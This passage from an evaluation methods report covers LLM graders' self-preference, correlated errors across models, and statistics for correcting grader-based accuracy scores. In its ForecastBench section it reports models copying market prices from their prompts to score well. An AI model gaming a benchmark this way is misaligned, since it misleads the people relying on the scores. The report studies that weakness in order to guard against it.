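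After this control, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, mostly in larger models. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarisation tests from 2024, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than equally inferior ones by other models. This casts doubt on how much of the original finding was due to authorship, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was free of self-preference, because the tests had only 59 and 104 such cases for GPT-4 and another AI model decided which summaries were inferior.

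The library's remedy depends on why the grader makes mistakes. If a grader favours its own family's writing, a grader from another developer should help. If a grader accepts a false claim because it lacks the information to reject it, the library has to provide an answer key or better papers.

Graders do seem to show some favouritism towards models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers 9,312 times, with no model judging its own. The simplest way to look for bias is to compare a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. That measure made Qwen look strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

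Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from Qwen and 54.4% from the other graders, while Yi's received 49.7% from Yi and 42.1% from the others. The bias was 7.6 points for both families and averaged 6.7 points across all four. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Much of it may come from familiarity, because text from a grader's own family was easier for it to predict.

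Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task that removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the graders weren't told the source. Labelling an answer as the grader's own or someone else's was enough to raise or lower its marks, even when the label was false. This is another reason to remove the product's name before grading.

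### Whether newer models share more mistakes

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. They found that mistakes overlapped more as accuracy rose, even after allowing for chance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for company and architecture.

The evidence about release date itself is weaker. In *The One-Word Census*, newer models from six large providers tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. When small models and flagships were compared separately, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The paper also studied word choices rather than errors.

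How closely two models' errors correlate depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between most leading models' deviation scores on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, however, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair (0.60), and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) forecasting errors from the two companies' models correlated at 0.74. Even if two graders' errors were independent on another task, the library can't assume they will be independent on rare diseases.

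Better models can also share fewer mistakes in total but a larger proportion of the mistakes they make. Suppose a tool and its grader are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, with r = 0.4. By the formula above, both are wrong on about 10%. If newer versions are each wrong on 5%, with r = 0.6, both are wrong on about 3%. Clinicians would see fewer errors, but the grader would miss 62% of the tool's mistakes instead of 52%.

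On balance, the library should expect a leading model to share many mistakes with a tool built on another leading model. Most of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is still uncertain how many mistakes current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share.

### What a panel of graders adds

Many evaluators respond to these problems by averaging the marks of several graders from different developers. If the graders' errors are correlated, the average is less reliable than their number suggests. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the effect from the variance of an average. Suppose n graders' errors each have variance s², and every pair of graders has correlation r. Then:

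Variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The average of m independent graders would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent graders:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five graders with r = 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The number can't exceed 1/r, however many graders the library adds.

| Correlation r | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Limit |
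|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula describes averaged scores, so it doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. It also assumes the same correlation between every pair of graders and leaves out any bias they all share. Averaging can't remove that bias, whether the scores come from a panel or from repeated runs.

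Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for the average member and 71.8% for the best one. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel therefore makes sense for a buyer who can't tell which grader is best, but the library's qualifying test should help identify the best one. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the apparent errors were matters of opinion. Still, on the 179 items with the clearest human agreement,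 the effective number rose only to 2.7.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a panel fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a calculation from pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key, but no vote can correct the result when every model really does fail.

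Choosing graders from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

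A grader's own accuracy often matters more than its model family. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. A related grader that is wrong on 10%, and whose errors correlate with the assistant's at r = 0.36, shares 6.3 mistakes with it per 100 questions. An unrelated grader that is wrong on 20%, with r = 0.26, shares 8.2. The library would do better with the related grader, provided it and the assistant share only a developer. If they also share a base model, r could be much higher.

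A panel dilutes the bias of one developer's grader towards related tools. If one grader in three gives a related tool 6.7 extra points, the panel's average rises by only 2.2, and leaving that grader out removes the extra points. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between model families. A panel also can't catch an error that every member has learned, such as an outdated dose.

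The graders are most likely to agree on confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper type of automatic grader was confidently wrong. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, where about 50% would be expected. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than expected by chance.

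*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) seems to point the other way. Five leading models rated 997 claims on a five-point scale from true to false, and all five gave the same rating on only 37% of them. The lead author is chief executive of Lenz, the fact-checking platform that supplied and reworded the claims, and the other two are students. Lenz has an interest in showing that one general model isn't enough to check a fact, but it has published the verdicts, so others can recount them.

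The headline figure also makes the disagreement sound larger than it was. On 40% of the claims, the verdicts were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". They were at least two steps apart on 23% of all claims and 30% of health claims. The study had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show how many of the 365 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Models that often disagree can still make the same mistakes on the claims where they agree.

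### Checking a grader against a particular tool

The library should first ask the vendor, in writing, which base model and version the assistant uses, whether its training included another model's output, and whether the vendor will announce changes. It can then avoid graders built on the same base model. If the vendor won't answer, the library can compare the assistant's wrong answers with those of several leading models. An unusually close match, like the one between Text Unicorn and Palmyra, suggests an undisclosed link between the two models.

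Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to check for shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The library writes pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "the starting dose is above 10 mg" and "the starting dose is 10 mg or below". It gives each claim separately to two graders. If both graders accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The check misses mistakes that are consistent across the pair, though. If both graders learned an old dose of 20 mg and the current one is 10 mg, they will wrongly accept the first claim and reject the second, and they will appear to agree on the truth.

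To look for favouritism, the library can have a related and an unrelated grader mark the same answers. It should include answers from a second tool that isn't related to either grader, because one grader may simply be more lenient. Suppose the acceptance rates are:

| | Assistant | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Related grader | 80% | 70% |
| Unrelated grader | 73% | 69% |

The related grader accepts 7 percentage points more of the assistant's claims than the other grader does, but only 1 point more of the second tool's. The 6-point difference may be due to bias towards the assistant, or the related grader may be better at recognising the assistant's correct answers. The specialists can find out which by marking a sample of the claims on which the two graders disagree.

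Two recent evaluations show why the second tool is useful. In *MemLens* (2026), a Qwen grader wrongly accepted 29 answers and wrongly rejected only two, but it was no more lenient toward Qwen models than toward others. In *User as Code* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded seven systems that all ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 then regraded all 7,700 answers, and the ranking held. This supports the ranking but doesn't rule out favouritism, which would have raised all seven scores together.

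A grader from another developer isn't automatically independent. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on Indian financial regulations. It replaced its original grader, which was one of the 12, with a model from an unrelated family. The paper calls the new grader "cross-model" rather than independent, and pairs it with human adjudication because that grader is a small model that could be wrong.

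The most direct check uses questions that the assistant is known to get wrong. The library can ask the assistant and each candidate grader 200 questions with answers in current drug labels. Suppose the assistant gets 30 wrong and one candidate gets 20 wrong, including 12 of the same questions, and on nine of those 12 the two give the same wrong answer. There are three ways to report the overlap:

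- Kim and colleagues' measure is the share of joint failures with the same answer, 9/12 or 75%.
- *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all questions that at least one system got wrong, which gives 9/38 or 24%.
- The share of the assistant's mistakes that the candidate repeats is 9/30 or 30%.

The library should use the last figure to compare candidates, because it estimates the proportion of the assistant's errors that the grader would miss if it marked from memory. With only 30 mistakes, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so small differences between candidates mean little. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that estimates of shared error can also be wrong, without any warning, if the people who build a reference set, such as this answer key,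 share the graders' biases.

If one candidate repeats far fewer of the assistant's mistakes than the others, the library should give it the full qualifying test. If they all repeat many of the same mistakes, changing graders or adding more won't help much, and the library should use the specialists' time to write answer keys for the topics where those mistakes occur.

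## Scoring a tool against the reference model's own forecasts

Besides grading the assistant's answers, the reference model can provide its own as a baseline, which is most useful for forecasts. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that estimates the chance that a new drug for a rare metabolic disease will be approved within a year, and the hospital wants to use these estimates to plan its drug budget. For one drug, the assistant gives 70% and the reference model gives 60%.

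The library could store both forecasts until the regulator decides, then compare their Brier scores, as Gooen proposed. The reference model could then score worse than the assistant. Alternatively, the library could score the assistant today by how far its 70% is from the reference model's 60%. This procedure is easy to confuse with the first because it uses the same forecasts, but it treats the reference model's forecast as correct even if it is mistaken.

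Scoring the tool by its distance from the reference model's forecasts is still tempting, because regulators rule on few drugs for these diseases each year and the library has to decide about its subscription before there are enough rulings to score the tool against.

### When closeness to the reference indicates accuracy

Let t be the true chance of an event. The tool's forecast is t + d and the reference model's is t + e, so d and e are their errors. The squared distance between the two forecasts is (d − e)². Writing E for the average over many questions:

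E[(d − e)²] = E[d²] + E[e²] − 2E[de]

The library wants to know E[d²], the tool's own squared error. Scoring tools against outcomes would show how they differ in E[d²]. A tool's expected Brier score is E[d²] plus the average of t(1 − t), and that average depends only on how uncertain the events are, so it is the same for every tool that answers the same questions.

A tool's distance from the reference model includes two terms besides the tool's own squared error. The first, E[e²], is the reference's squared error. It raises every tool's distance by the same amount, so the reference's inaccuracy alone doesn't change the ranking. The second term depends on E[de] and can change the ranking. If a tool tends to err in the same direction as the reference, E[de] is positive and the tool's distance shrinks. The ranking stays the same when E[de] is equal for every tool, such as when it is always zero.

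That requires the reference model's errors to average zero as well as be uncorrelated with the tools' errors, unless all the tools have the same average error. If the reference model puts approvals five points too low on average, a tool that also leans low will have a positive E[de] even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

One question is enough to show a reversal. Suppose a drug's true chance of approval is 70%.

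| | Forecast | Squared distance from the reference | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | – | 0.22 |
| Tool A | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Tool B | 60% | 0 | 0.22 |

Tool A's expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and tool B's is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. Lower is better on both measures, so A is the better forecaster, but B scores better on distance from the reference model's forecast because it repeats that model's mistake.

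Over many questions, the result depends on which tools share the reference model's errors. Suppose tool A's forecasts are typically off by 5 percentage points, tool B's by 15 and the reference model's by 10, and none of them run high or low overall. A's true squared error is 0.0025 and B's is 0.0225. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of models from Anthropic and Google, which can serve as an example of a strong correlation.

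| Whose errors correlate with the reference's (0.74) | A's average distance | B's average distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool's | 0.0125 | 0.0325 | A |
| Both tools' | 0.0051 | 0.0103 | A |
| Only B's | 0.0125 | 0.0103 | B |

If both tools share the reference model's errors equally, A still leads, but by about 0.005 instead of 0.02. If only B shares them, B wins even though its forecasts are three times as far off as A's. The riskiest comparison is therefore between a tool built on a relative of the reference model and one that isn't.

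The ranking can also reverse when both tools share the reference's errors equally, if both are more accurate than the reference. If A's typical error is 3 points, B's is 7, and both tools' errors have a correlation of 0.74 with the reference's, A's distance from the reference is 0.0065 and B's is 0.0045. B scores better despite being less accurate because its typical error is closer in size to the reference's.

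Despite these risks, scoring by distance takes far fewer questions than scoring by outcomes. A drug with a 70% chance of approval still fails to win it 30% of the time, and that luck makes Brier scores noisy. In the case where neither tool shares the reference's errors, A's lead of 0.02 would be twice its standard error after about 20 questions if the library scored by distance. Scoring by outcomes would take about 220 questions if every event had a 70% chance, which is more rulings on drugs for rare metabolic diseases than any library will see in a year.

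Once some outcomes are known, the library can check whether distance is misleading it. For forecasts a and b from the two tools, a reference forecast r and an outcome z (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), simple algebra gives:

Brier gap = distance gap + 2 × average of (a − b)(r − z)

Both gaps are A's score minus B's. In the single-question example, the distance gap is +0.01, the last term averages −0.02, and the Brier gap is −0.01, so A is behind on distance but ahead on Brier score. If the last term's average is far from zero, the reference's errors favour one tool. The term is about as noisy as the Brier scores, so a few dozen outcomes would reveal only a large distortion.

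### Precedents in human forecasting

This problem arose earlier in forecasting contests. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in a scoring rule with a stand-in that is available immediately, such as a combination of many people's forecasts. With squared error, forecasters still do best by stating their honest probabilities as long as the stand-in is unbiased, which is the no-lean condition again. On data from a large geopolitical tournament, proxy scores were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions.

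*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts on questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. The method rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. The idea is that if each group expects the other to aim for the truth, each will do best by aiming for it too. On questions that could be checked, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by ordinary scoring.

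Both methods use a crowd as the target, and individual mistakes in a crowd partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single model. Members of one human group also can't look up the other group's median in advance, whereas a vendor can ask a public model any question and copy its answer. If the library does score by distance, it should at least keep its choice of reference model secret until it has collected the forecasts.

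### How ForecastBench stopped rewarding copies

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI forecasters with people, has used both procedures. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The original rule in ForecastBench (2025) scored answers to market questions by their distance from the crowd's forecast until the questions resolved, and against the outcome after that. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) noted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system could match the crowd's forecast just by finding the market and repeating its price.

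Some models copied market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants on its tournament leaderboard the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

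ForecastBench no longer seems to count unresolved market questions, though the evidence is indirect. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), uses the benchmark's code and data to reproduce the published market score of the superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) from the 57 of their market questions that had resolved. ForecastBench now uses the market price as a baseline, as Gooen proposes doing with a model's forecasts. For each resolved question, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a forecaster who could copy the price on the due date would get exactly zero.

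The market baseline is very hard to beat on this measure. By August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than the market, and none had done significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. A system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively. ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the market price in the prompt. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, including the price raised their median score from 51.5 to 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse.

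A buyer who saw only the 68.1 would have credited those models with the market's forecasting skill. The library could make the same mistake if the assistant can search the web, because the assistant may find a published forecast and repeat it. The library can avoid this by calculating the score that copying published forecasts would have earned on the same questions and printing it beside the assistant's score.

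The library should also report the margin itself, not a rescaled index, because the index changes with the pool of questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder for the market. The superforecasters had made all their forecasts in July 2024, and their margin over the market hadn't changed.

Even a margin over a baseline depends somewhat on the questions. Dominus estimates that when the market's Brier score on a question rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on questions where the market scores worse. Subtracting a baseline removes much, but not all, of the effect of difficulty, so two tools' margins are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

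### How good the reference's forecasts are

A more accurate reference limits how much shared errors can distort the score. The term E[de] can't exceed the tool's typical error multiplied by the reference's, so halving the reference's typical error halves that maximum.

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

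| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equally skilled. For spring, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with the professionals having a real advantage of several points.

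The library would probably use one model, though, and single bots did worse than the team. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A library that wants a stronger reference could average forecasts from only the several forecasters with good records.

ForecastBench provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems in July 2026 as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison relies on a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts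 for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is better evidence because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

Neither test has much to do with rare diseases. Typical questions in Metaculus' spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Newspapers cover such matters every day, while a drug for a few hundred patients may get one press release a year. The library could write 50 questions about approvals and trial results across all rare diseases, collect the reference model's forecasts now, and score them as the answers arrive. A fixed version of the model slowly gets worse as its training falls out of date, so if a tool's lead over it grows, the model's age may be part of the reason.

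### Testing on events that have already happened

To avoid the wait, the library could backtest both systems by telling them to forecast last year's approvals as if they didn't know the results. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers leak into these forecasts.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose the library asks in December 2026 whether a drug will win approval before 2030, and includes only questions that have been settled. A drug still awaiting a decision can't be in the set, so a system that knows how the library built it can infer that the answer is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, required no forecasting for this kind of reason. The library can avoid this by using only questions for which either a yes or a no could have been confirmed by the test date,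 such as whether the drug won approval before July 2026.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because news reports describe what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of that dataset was too specific in this way. They then trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions, without any documents, and tested it on the rest. Using only the wording of the questions and options, it picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

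Search tools also leak later information, even with a date limit. A page that a search engine dated to 14 January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned material on American politics, though the date became associated with politics only in 2021. The pages may be old, but the search engine ranks them using later data. The library would have to give both systems a fixed set of papers saved at the time, and many commercial tools don't allow that.

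Finally, a model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a visit, but the safe rule is to use only events after a model's release. For a product with live search or a hidden base model, that leaves hardly any past events.

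Leakage distorts the comparison when it helps one system more than the other. If the reference model's training ended in September 2026 and the assistant's base model stopped learning in January, the reference model could remember the answers to questions from the spring, while the assistant would have to forecast them. The assistant would then seem worse than the baseline only because its base model was older. Metaculus' review of the evidence, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, gives leaks like these as one reason to distrust claims that bots have matched superforecasters when those claims rest on backtests. A backtest can still rule out a tool that does badly despite the leakage, but a good result should only qualify the tool for a live test, in which both systems answer on the same day and the library waits for the questions to resolve.

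A live test still can't separate skill from one lucky bet. Suppose most of next year's approvals depend on whether the regulator relaxes its rules for small trials, and there is a 50% chance that it will. A tool that raises every forecast as if the rules will be relaxed has an even chance of finishing far ahead of a tool that honestly averages over both possibilities. Paleka and colleagues work through a similar case with biased coins, in which the honest forecaster is always beaten by someone who bet on the hidden bias. If the library compares ten tools over one year, the winner may well have made such a bet. Testing over several periods, with a different hidden factor in each, makes that less likely.

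### Letting a model settle the questions

Scoring forecasts also requires looking up what happened, and models can do most of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system of web research agents that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for an earlier system. Metaculus already runs two-week contests in which software writes and resolves about 60 questions.

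Good Judgment had worse results. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that AI systems in the firm's own trials wrote questions about data that didn't exist and left the conditions for a "yes" ambiguous. Those trials concerned complex topics, where it is harder to write a clear question than it is for a company's quarterly sales.

A 5% error rate in settling questions raises the Brier scores of confident forecasts most. Suppose two tools forecast 100 events that all happen, one giving each a 98% chance and the other 90%. Their Brier scores should be 0.0004 and 0.0100. If the model that settles the questions wrongly records five of the events as not having happened, the scores become 0.0484 and 0.0500. The first tool still scores better, but its lead shrinks by five-sixths.

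Other scoring rules suffer more. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that a tool gave to the recorded outcome, so a single confident forecast on a wrongly settled question can ruin an average. Paleka and colleagues work out how a tool could protect itself. If a share η of the outcomes is wrong and true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tool gets its best expected score by never going closer to 0 or 1 than:

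2η / (1 + 2η)

If 5% of outcomes are wrong, this is about 9%. A tool that changed every 99% forecast to 91% would outscore one that reported its actual forecasts.

These calculations assume that the mistakes are random, but they may not be. If the reference model also settles the questions, it may interpret an ambiguous announcement as matching its own forecast. Suppose a regulator approves a drug for adults but not for children. A model that gave approval a 90% chance might record a yes where another would record a no. Its forecasts would then look better than they were, and so would those of any tool that made similar forecasts. This would bring back the bias that waiting for the outcome was meant to remove.

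The library can prevent most of this when it writes the questions. "Will the drug be approved?" is too vague, while "Will the regulator's public register list the drug for patients under 12 by 30 June 2027?" can be settled from one page. A model unrelated to the reference or the assistant can then read the register without seeing either forecast, and save the entry it relied on. The specialists check any case that model finds unclear, along with every recorded outcome to which either system gave less than a 10% chance. Errors in these unlikely outcomes distort the scores most, and there will be few to check if the forecasts are good. The library should also add a random sample of the other outcomes, because checking only the surprises would catch errors that make confident forecasts look worse than they were but miss errors that make them look better.

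## Correcting the scores and stating the uncertainty

The assistant's raw score of 80% (1,600 of 2,000 claims accepted) is affected by the grader's mistakes. In the validation sample, the specialists found 72 of 100 claims true and the grader accepted 78. The grader had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.61. The library can use these figures to correct the 80%.

Without a correction, the score looks far more certain than it is. For a score of 1,600 out of 2,000, the usual 95% interval is about 78% to 82%, but it covers only the uncertainty from which claims the library happened to draw. In simulations reported in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), intervals like this almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

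### Using the grader's error rates

The claims that the grader accepts are a mixture of true claims and false ones that it missed. If θ is the share of claims that are true, then:

Pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.80 + 0.607 − 1) / (0.931 + 0.607 − 1) = 0.407 / 0.538 = 0.76

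Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the other numbers. When J is 0.54, each percentage point of error in the pass rate moves the estimate by almost two points.

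With these error rates, the grader overstates the accuracy of tools that are right less than about 85% of the time and understates it for tools above that. It would accept 66% of the claims of a tool that was right half the time, and 90% of the claims of a tool that was right 95% of the time. The library therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

The corrected estimate is also uncertain because the error rates come from only 100 claims. With n claims marked by the grader alone, and m₁ true and m₀ false claims in the validation sample, Lee and colleagues give its variance as:

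Variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00008, 0.00050 and 0.00051. Dividing their sum by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.062. With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from 64% to 89%. Grading thousands more claims would barely narrow the interval, because it would shrink only the first term.

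The specialists' own count, 72 out of 100, has a standard error of 0.045, so in this example it is more precise than the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how accurate a grader must be for the correction to improve precision. When 72% of claims are true and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least about 0.87. They estimated these rates for seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

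### Using the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the pass rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It adds the average difference between the expert and grader marks on the validation sample:

Estimate = 0.80 + (0.72 − 0.78) = 0.74

The standard error combines the uncertainty in the pass rate on the 2,000 claims with the uncertainty in the average difference between the experts' and the grader's marks. The pass rate has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 = 0.00008. Of the 100 claims marked by both, the experts and grader agreed on 84 (a difference of 0), the experts alone accepted 5 (+1), and the grader alone accepted 11 (−1). These differences have a variance of 0.156, so their average has a variance of 0.156 / 100 = 0.00156. The standard error is √(0.00008 + 0.00156), or about 0.041, and the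 95% interval is 66% to 82%.

Without the grader, the specialists would have needed to mark about 123 claims to get the same precision. The grader's 2,000 marks add only as much precision as about 23 extra expert marks, because the library has only 100 claims from which to estimate the grader's error. The grader got 16 of those claims wrong, so the differences between its marks and the experts' vary nearly as much as the expert marks themselves (a variance of 0.156 against 0.202). Even an unlimited number of grader marks would add only as much precision as about 29 extra expert marks.

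The library can do somewhat better by giving the grader less weight. The grader accepted 80% of the 2,000 claims but 78% of the sample, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer true claims than the rest. The methods differ in how much they make of that gap of two points:

Estimate = 0.72 + weight × (0.80 − 0.78)

| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 0.72 | 0.045 |
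| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.037 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 1 | 0.74 | 0.041 |
| Error-rate correction | 1/J = 1.86 | 0.76 | 0.062 |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error-rate correction has this form too. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's marks track the experts', and using it raises the value of the grader's marks to about 48 extra expert marks. If the grader were no better than chance, the best weight would be close to 0 and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the experts' marks, whereas the error-rate correction would become very unstable. The library should choose its method in advance, or it may be tempted to pick the estimate it likes best.

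These standard errors assume that the 2,000 claims are independent, but the claims come from 400 answers, and one bad source can make every claim in an answer wrong. In the worst case, when all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together, the 2,000 claims carry only as much information as 400 independent claims. The standard error of plain prediction-powered inference then rises to 0.044, and nearly all the benefit of the grader disappears. The library can account for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on thousands of random redraws of the data, as long as it redraws whole answers rather than single claims.

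The 0.74 also leaves out the 80 claims on which the grader answered "cannot tell". If the specialists find that 50 of them are true, the accuracy for all 2,080 claims is (0.74 × 2,000 + 50) / 2,080, or just under 74%.

### Why borrowed error rates mislead

Expert marks are expensive, so the library might be tempted to take the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a published test on general medical questions. Suppose such a test gives the 0.93 and 0.61 used above, but the grader knows less about rare metabolic diseases and its specificity there is really 0.40. The same pass rate of 80% then implies:

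θ = (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.40 − 1) ≈ 0.60

The library would report that the assistant is right 76% of the time when the true figure is about 60%, and it could not detect the mistake from the grader's 2,000 marks.

Differences this large occur in practice. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge the reasoning in Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The judge's specificity was 0.34 in law and 0.80 in engineering.

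A grader's error rates can also differ between two tools in the same field. In biology, Fiedler found that Mistral Large accepted 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B, which was actually the better of the two.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 77% | 72% | +5 |
| Raw pass rate | 70% | 83% | −13 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | 24% | 58% | −33 |
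| Prediction-powered inference, each with its own sample | 81% | 66% | +15 |

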